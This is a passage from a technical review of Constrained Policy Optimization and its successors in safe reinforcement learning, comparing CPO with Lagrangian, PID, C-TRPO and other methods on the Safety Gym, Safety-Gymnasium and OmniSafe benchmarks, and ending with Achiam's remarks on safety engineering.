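$$\text{return} = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - 25)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - 25}, \qquad \text{cost rate} = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

$J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average undiscounted return and cost per episode at the end of training. A tiny minimum value keeps the denominator of the violation above zero. If PPO ended with 75 unsafe steps per episode and another algorithm with 35, the second algorithm's violation would be $10/50 = 0.2$. An algorithm with 25 or fewer unsafe steps per episode has a violation of zero.

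The cost rate $\rho_c$ is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It measures safety during learning, which CPO was designed to provide. An unnormalized rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit.

### The reversal

Averaged over all 18 environments, the results were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
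| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian methods more or less met it. Ray and colleagues wrote that this contradicted the 2017 result. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the results as preliminary but also as "overturning a previous result in the field".

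CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but this doesn't help its ranking. Because the benchmark treats safety as a constraint, it ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and compares return and cost rate only among agents that meet it. Part of CPO's extra return presumably came from unsafe steps, since cutting through a hazard is often the quickest way to the goal. Ray and colleagues tested only one limit, so their results do not show what return CPO would have achieved at the same cost as the Lagrangian methods.

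The worst result was on Doggo, the legged robot, where CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly more than that of PPO, which ignores cost. The constraint still had some effect, because TRPO, which also ignores cost, had a violation of 1.513. The Lagrangian methods kept violations to about 0.02 but did not teach the robot to do the task, with returns of 0.054 for the TRPO version and zero for the PPO version.

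The Point robot, the simplest in the benchmark, is a better test of whether an algorithm can be safe and useful at once, because it doesn't have to learn to walk. CPO failed here too, matching PPO's return (1.005) but with a violation of 0.353. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.565 with a violation of 0.014.

CPO's normalized violation was lower in the crowded environments (0.428) than in those with fewer obstacles (0.757), but much of this difference could come from the normalization rather than from safer behavior. Unconstrained agents hit far more obstacles in a crowded room, which makes the denominator larger. An excess of 20 unsafe steps counts as 0.57 if PPO's cost is 60, but only 0.11 if PPO's cost is 200.

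The reversal is also only partial. The complaint about PDO in 2017 was that its cost exceeded the limit at some points during training. Safety Gym's violation measure covers only the end of training, and its cost rate adds up all the cost before that, so a method can swing above and below the limit and still score well. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of the cost rate, and Achiam reports in his thesis that Lagrangian methods did oscillate in Safety Gym. The benchmark did overturn the belief that CPO is the safer choice overall, since CPO's average cost rate was about 2.4 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian.

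### Possible causes

Several things changed between the two studies, and hardly any experiment separates them.

| Difference | 2017 | 2019 | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle and Gather | 18 environments with random layouts | None |
| Cost shaping | In four of five environments | None | In 2017 only, on two ant tasks |
| Tuning of the Lagrangian method | Two learning rates for the multiplier | By hand | None across the two studies |
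| Runs per batch | 50 to about 3,300 | 30 (Point, Car) or 60 (Doggo) | None |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units | None |

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. That inference is plausible, but because they drew it from CPO's failure, it cannot also explain that failure. Achiam's thesis is more specific about the errors. The results indicated that CPO had kept its *estimate* of the cost within the limit, so he concluded that the estimate was wrong.

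Lagrangian methods also use approximate gradients, but they probably coped better because they keep responding to the measured cost for as long as it stays too high. Suppose the true cost after every update is 10 higher than estimated. At a cost of 35 with a limit of 25, CPO calculates a step that should bring the cost down to 25, but the cost stays at 35. Since CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, it can repeat this mistake throughout training. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the cost came down, whatever the source of the error. If this explanation is right, the same recalculation that let CPO react quickly in 2017 hurt it in 2019. The explanation fits the results, but the benchmark did not test it, for example by shrinking the trust region to see whether CPO's excess cost shrank as well.

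Batch size may have contributed. In 2017 CPO followed the limit most exactly in the two point environments, where it estimated each update from at least 770 runs. In Safety Gym it had only 30 or 60 runs per update. The comparison is only suggestive, because the environments with many short runs were also the easiest.

The missing cost shaping probably explains less of the disagreement between the two studies than one might expect. Ray and colleagues left out the risk predictor used for shaping, but in 2017 CPO followed the limit almost exactly in Point-Gather without shaping and came close on the two ant tasks. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym had no shaping either. Shaping might still matter more in harder environments, where it has to compensate for larger errors, but no experiment in either study tests this.

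Later evidence shows that a margin can make CPO safe, but with less reward. *AutoCost* (2023) tested cost limits below zero, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1.0 it reached zero, but its reward dropped sharply. *AutoCost* attributes this to the impossible limit, which makes CPO ignore the reward and only reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. CPO's cost gradient was therefore good enough to lead to safe behavior when CPO ignored the reward. However, setting an impossible limit is a much cruder intervention than cost shaping, and the results are weak evidence of how CPO would perform with a modest margin under a limit of 25.

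The weakness of the 2017 baseline looks like a more serious explanation. The learning rate that worked better for PDO's multiplier, 0.01, was also the highest that Achiam and colleagues tried, so a higher one might have worked better still. At that rate, if a point robot hits one bomb per run over its limit, the multiplier rises by 0.01 per update and would need 1,000 updates to reach 10, the value at which a bomb cancels out an apple. For a Safety Gym robot 50 unsafe steps over its limit, it would take 20 updates. PDO may have looked slow in 2017 partly because its multiplier's learning rate was low. Better tuning of PDO could explain why the Lagrangian methods improved, but not why CPO stopped meeting its limits.

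Tuning also limits what the 2019 result can prove. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warned against taking the results as the best each class could do. CPO may therefore have done badly because of poor settings, though a poor implementation seems unlikely given who was involved. The benchmark used only three seeds per environment, but CPO failed consistently enough across robots that chance is not a good explanation.

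By 2021 Achiam had softened the 2017 claims. His thesis repeats the original comparison but limits CPO's advantage to "these experiments" and adds that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". Elsewhere in the thesis he writes that reported differences between deep learning methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. He does not apply this to CPO. The most direct way to check whether it applies would be to run the 2019 Lagrangian methods on the 2017 tasks. The Safety Gym code includes a version of one of those tasks, Circle, which Ray and colleagues provided for debugging and left out of the benchmark.

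## From 2020 to 2026: successors, and CPO as a baseline

After Safety Gym, Achiam and Abbeel worked on the Lagrangian method that had outperformed their own algorithm, CPO. Its multiplier was known to adjust slowly, which let the cost swing above and below the limit. In 2020, they and Adam Stooke published a remedy called PID Lagrangian methods, which Achiam's thesis includes as a chapter.

### A multiplier that reacts to the present

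To the integral control of an ordinary multiplier, PID control adds a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier with all three:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit, $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running total, and $\partial_k = \max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest rise in cost. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term.

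Suppose the limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.01 and the other two constants are 0.02. The cost has been steady at 15, rises to 35 and falls back to 25. (In real training the multiplier would also change the cost.)

| Cost | Integral only | Integral and proportional | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

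With the integral term alone, the multiplier lags behind the cost as usual. The proportional term makes the multiplier peak when the cost does. The derivative term responds to the cost's rise from 15 to 25, so it acts before any violation. The integral term is still necessary because without it the penalty would vanish whenever the cost settled at the limit, and the cost would climb again.

The proportional and integral terms together are equivalent to a 1969 method that adds a penalty on the square of the violation, but the derivative term was new. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smoothed both added terms and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

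They tested the method on four Safety Gym environments, with PPO as the underlying algorithm. On Doggo's Button task, costs under the ordinary multiplier oscillated around each limit they tried, from 50 to 200. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation while keeping the return good. It also reduced the total excess over the limit, summed across training, in all four environments when $K_I$ was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term was fast enough to control the cost by itself, but in the Button task it made the multiplier swing between extremes and the return fell. The derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

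A second change dealt with the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right Lagrange multiplier also grows tenfold, and all the constants need retuning. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then went almost the same way whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

These results were better than those of the 2019 Lagrangian methods, but Stooke and colleagues did not run CPO. PID control also gives no bound on the cost of the next policy. The agents started with random networks and could still exceed the limit while they learned.

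In his 2021 thesis, Achiam presents this work as a change of direction prompted by finding CPO's limits in Safety Gym. He also points to a limitation that better multipliers cannot remove. Algorithms of this type learn only from the current policy's data and then discard it, so they must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them. He recommends algorithms that store past experience or learn a model of their environment. The successors to CPO described below instead repair parts of its update.

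### Replacing steps of the update

Projection-based CPO (PCPO), which Yang and coauthors published in 2020, splits CPO's constrained step in two. It first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost, then moves to the closest policy that meets the cost limit. In the earlier two-weight example, where the policy is 0.05 under its limit, PCPO would take the TRPO step $(0.1, 0.1)$ and pull it back to $(0.05, 0.1)$. CPO's step, $(0.05, 0.132)$, raises estimated cost by the same amount but gains more return, because it reaches the edge of the trust region. PCPO may therefore give up reward with no gain in estimated safety.

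FOCOPS, also from 2020, replaces CPO's linear and quadratic approximations and its conjugate gradient method. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross derived a formula for the best update over all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent, and trained the network toward that ideal policy by ordinary gradient descent. CPO's bound on the excess cost applies to the ideal policy but not to the network's approximation of it. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, whereas FOCOPS carries a multiplier over between updates, as a Lagrangian method does.

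Zhang and colleagues reported that their method earned a higher return than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on five of six tasks in which robots had to walk under a speed limit. The later benchmarks described below show that this advantage did not extend to navigation among obstacles.

### A trust region that contains only safe policies

In CPO, the cost limit affects an update only when the step would otherwise cross it. C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the limit affect updates earlier by changing how the algorithm measures distance between policies. It adds a barrier term to the usual KL divergence, which grows as the new policy uses up the margin $m$ between the current cost and the limit. The exact version of this distance becomes infinite at the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only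 safe policies.

In the code, the change amounts to a different matrix in the trust-region constraint. With the settings that Milosevic and colleagues used, it is

$$H_C = H + \frac{1}{m}\,b\,b^\top$$

where $H$ is the original matrix and $b$ is the gradient of the cost. Steps that raise the cost become more "expensive" as the margin shrinks. The same example, 0.05 under the limit, shows the effect:

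| Method | Step | Estimated change in cost | Estimated change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.100 | +0.200 |
| PCPO | (0.05, 0.1) | +0.050 | +0.150 |
| CPO | (0.05, 0.132) | +0.050 | +0.182 |
| C-TRPO | (0.007, 0.138) | +0.007 | +0.145 |

CPO uses the whole margin in one update, so any error in its estimate causes a violation. C-TRPO uses about an eighth of the margin and gains less from that update. It can make up the difference in later updates, because the barrier changes the route to the best safe policy but leaves that policy the same.

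The ideal form of C-TRPO has a stronger guarantee than CPO. If training starts with a safe policy and the algorithm can compute the new distance exactly, no update violates the limit. But the exact distance depends on the candidate policy's true cost, which C-TRPO has to estimate in the same way as CPO. The practical version therefore has a modified form of CPO's guarantee, in which the bound on the estimate's error replaces the trust-region size $\delta$ with $\delta$ minus the part that the barrier term takes up. In the example, this lowers the error term by only about 2%, and most of the practical benefit comes from the unused margin.

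When estimation errors push the policy over the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps as CPO does, but continues until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. To check whether this rule alone explained their results, Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO. It made CPO safer, but C-TRPO without the rule still accumulated less excess cost than CPO with it.

In June 2025 the same three researchers applied the idea to PPO. Their method, Central Path PPO, changes PPO's training objective to keep successive policies close to the path a barrier method would follow inside the safe set.

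### Limiting the probability of a bad run

All of these methods still limit the average cost. Cantelli CPO, which appeared in January 2026, limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds $d$. It does this through the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability is at most $q$ if

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)\sigma^2 \le (d-\mu)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu \le d$$

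The Cantelli condition is the least strict rule that uses only the mean and variance and holds for every distribution of costs, but it can still be very strict in a particular case. Suppose the delivery robot, whose fast route has 4 unsafe steps, may exceed 1 unsafe step in at most 10% of runs. The condition lets it take the fast route in only 0.7% of runs. It is so strict here because rare, large costs produce a high variance.

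Tangri and Calliess accept the extra caution because the condition is easier to estimate. If the designer permits a violation in 1% of runs, a batch of 50 runs will more often than not contain no violations, so counting them gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. The condition instead uses the mean and variance, which every run helps to estimate.

CPO requires a quantity that adds up step by step, and the square of a total does not obviously do so. The solution is to add the running total $y_t$ to what the agent observes and assign $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$ to each step (ignoring discounting). For two unsafe steps, this gives 1 and then 3, which add up to $2^2 = 4$. In tests on three environments, Tangri and Calliess found that only their method reliably met the probability limit in all three.

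### CPO in the benchmark collections

Safety Gym soon became outdated because it relied on an interface to its physics simulator that received no support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended it as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the three robots, adjusted Point and Car to stop them shaking, and added tasks in which the cost depends on the robot's speed. Their Circle task has the same kind of solution as the one from 2017. They also released a library of 16 algorithms and analyzed them in 54 environments.

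*OmniSafe* (2023) describes another library for safe reinforcement learning, designed to make algorithms easy to combine and compare. It classes CPO and PCPO as "second-order" methods, which use the curvature matrix $H$. A researcher can add CPO to an experiment by putting its name in a list, which probably helps explain why new papers keep including it.

OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives results after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The accompanying script uses five seeds. CPO's average cost was under the limit in all six speed tasks and over it in all eight navigation tasks, where it ranged from 28.8 to 48.9.

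CPO's violation, calculated as in Safety Gym, is still lower than in 2019. It averages about 0.16 on the eight navigation tasks, compared with 0.35 for the Point robot and 0.59 over the whole benchmark in 2019. The robots, the mix of tasks and the code all changed in between, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. At the end of training, TRPO-Lagrangian was still safer than CPO, with an average violation of about 0.03 on the same eight tasks. CPO earned a higher return on only three of them.

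### CPO beside C-TRPO

Milosevic and colleagues trained ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 10 million steps with five seeds each. Besides the final return and cost, they measured total excess, the sum of all cost above the limit over training. Unlike in Safety Gym's cost rate, time spent under the limit cannot offset violations in this measure.

| Task | Return: CPO / C-TRPO | Final cost: CPO / C-TRPO | Total excess: CPO / C-TRPO / TRPO-Lagrangian |
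|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 3,107 / 3,099 | 25.1 / 18.8 | 1,324 / 244 / 2,774 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,824 / 2,834 | 23.1 / 20.0 | 1,142 / 105 / 2,547 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5,570 / 5,513 | 16.2 / 12.2 | 117 / 186 / 1,110 |
| Hopper, speed | 1,696 / 1,669 | 25.7 / 20.4 | 3,568 / 1,056 / 6,076 |
| Racecar, Circle | 29.8 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 21.7 | 2,247 / 1,466 / 4,890 |
| Point, Goal | 20.4 / 20.9 | 28.2 / 29.6 | 2,532 / 2,460 / 4,095 |
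| Point, Push | 0.7 / 0.9 | 28.9 / 27.1 | 2,701 / 2,626 / 2,828 |
| Car, Button | 1.1 / 1.0 | 33.5 / 36.8 | 6,067 / 6,300 / 10,343 |

Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's return was competitive with that of the leading algorithms, and its excess was notably lower than that of the other high-return algorithms. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had less excess on most tasks, but its return on Circle was only 0.9. Compared with CPO, C-TRPO cut the excess sharply on three of the four speed tasks and by about a third on Circle. The two performed nearly the same on Goal, Push and Button, where both ended above 25, the usual limit in these benchmarks.

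Those last three tasks are the ones that came from Safety Gym, where CPO had failed in 2019. A safety margin helps with overshoot, but it does not make the cost easier to estimate. Milosevic and colleagues observed that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on accurate cost estimates.

CPO had less total excess than TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, although the difference on Push is too small to matter. This partly reconciles the 2017 and 2019 studies. CPO controlled the cost better during training, as the 2017 paper had claimed, while TRPO-Lagrangian more often ended at or under 25, as Safety Gym had found. Which is safer depends on whether the damage happens during training or after it. For a factory arm that learns on the job, total excess matters more.

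### CPO beside CSPO

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, ICML 2026) also compares a new Lagrangian method with CPO. While the cost is over the limit, the method adds a term proportional to the current excess to the stored multiplier, much as PID control does. It divides this term by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is weaker where the cost is more sensitive to small changes in the network.

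They ran CPO and ten other baselines in the OmniSafe library on nine tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table covers seven of the tasks:

| Task | CPO: return | CPO: cost | CSPO: return | CSPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid, speed | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Hopper, speed | 1,639 | 28.1 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Point, Goal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
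| Point, Button | 7.0 | 25.0 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| Car, Goal | 26.7 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Car, Button | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.70 | 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit on four of the seven tasks, usually by only two or three unsafe steps, and its return was often close to CSPO's. Belouadah and colleagues chose one correction strength for CSPO in the speed tasks and another in the navigation tasks, which may account for some of CSPO's lead.

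The other successors did less well in their results. C-TRPO had a lower return than CPO on all seven tasks and exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a lower return (15.6) and a higher cost (30.8) than CPO. PID control on top of PPO earned a return of only 6.4 there. The implementation may be the reason, because in OmniSafe's own results PID control on top of TRPO earned 19.2 on the corresponding task and stayed under the limit.

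Small differences between methods deserve some suspicion. CPO's cost on Car Goal was 43.3 in OmniSafe's results, but Belouadah and colleagues measured 27.4 with the same library, cost limit and number of steps.

The new runs also seem to leave out CPO's safety margin. The CPO settings that Belouadah and colleagues list do not include cost shaping, an added risk prediction that removed nearly all of CPO's excess cost in two tests in 2017. Because C-TRPO has a margin built in, comparing it with plain CPO does not show whether its new geometry works better than cost shaping. Running CPO with cost shaping on the same tasks would show this.

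### Simulated hazards and real ones

All the scores above come from simulators. Achiam warned in the last chapter of his thesis that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not whether a system is safe to deploy. Its hazards are crude versions of those a robot would meet, and AI systems in other fields face quite different ones.

Achiam traced the problem to a gap between AI safety research and older kinds of safety engineering. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers analyze hazards early, write down safety requirements and review them throughout a system's life. They also treat safety as a property of the whole system, since accidents can come from interactions between its parts. He thought that most AI safety researchers did not know these methods and risked reinventing them. He saw explicit constraints as a partial step toward this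 practice, because they make designers state their safety requirements.

An algorithm like CPO can help only after someone has done that work. Achiam's example was a system that answers medical questions: even the best constrained learning algorithm could not make its advice reliable unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and ways to test the answers.
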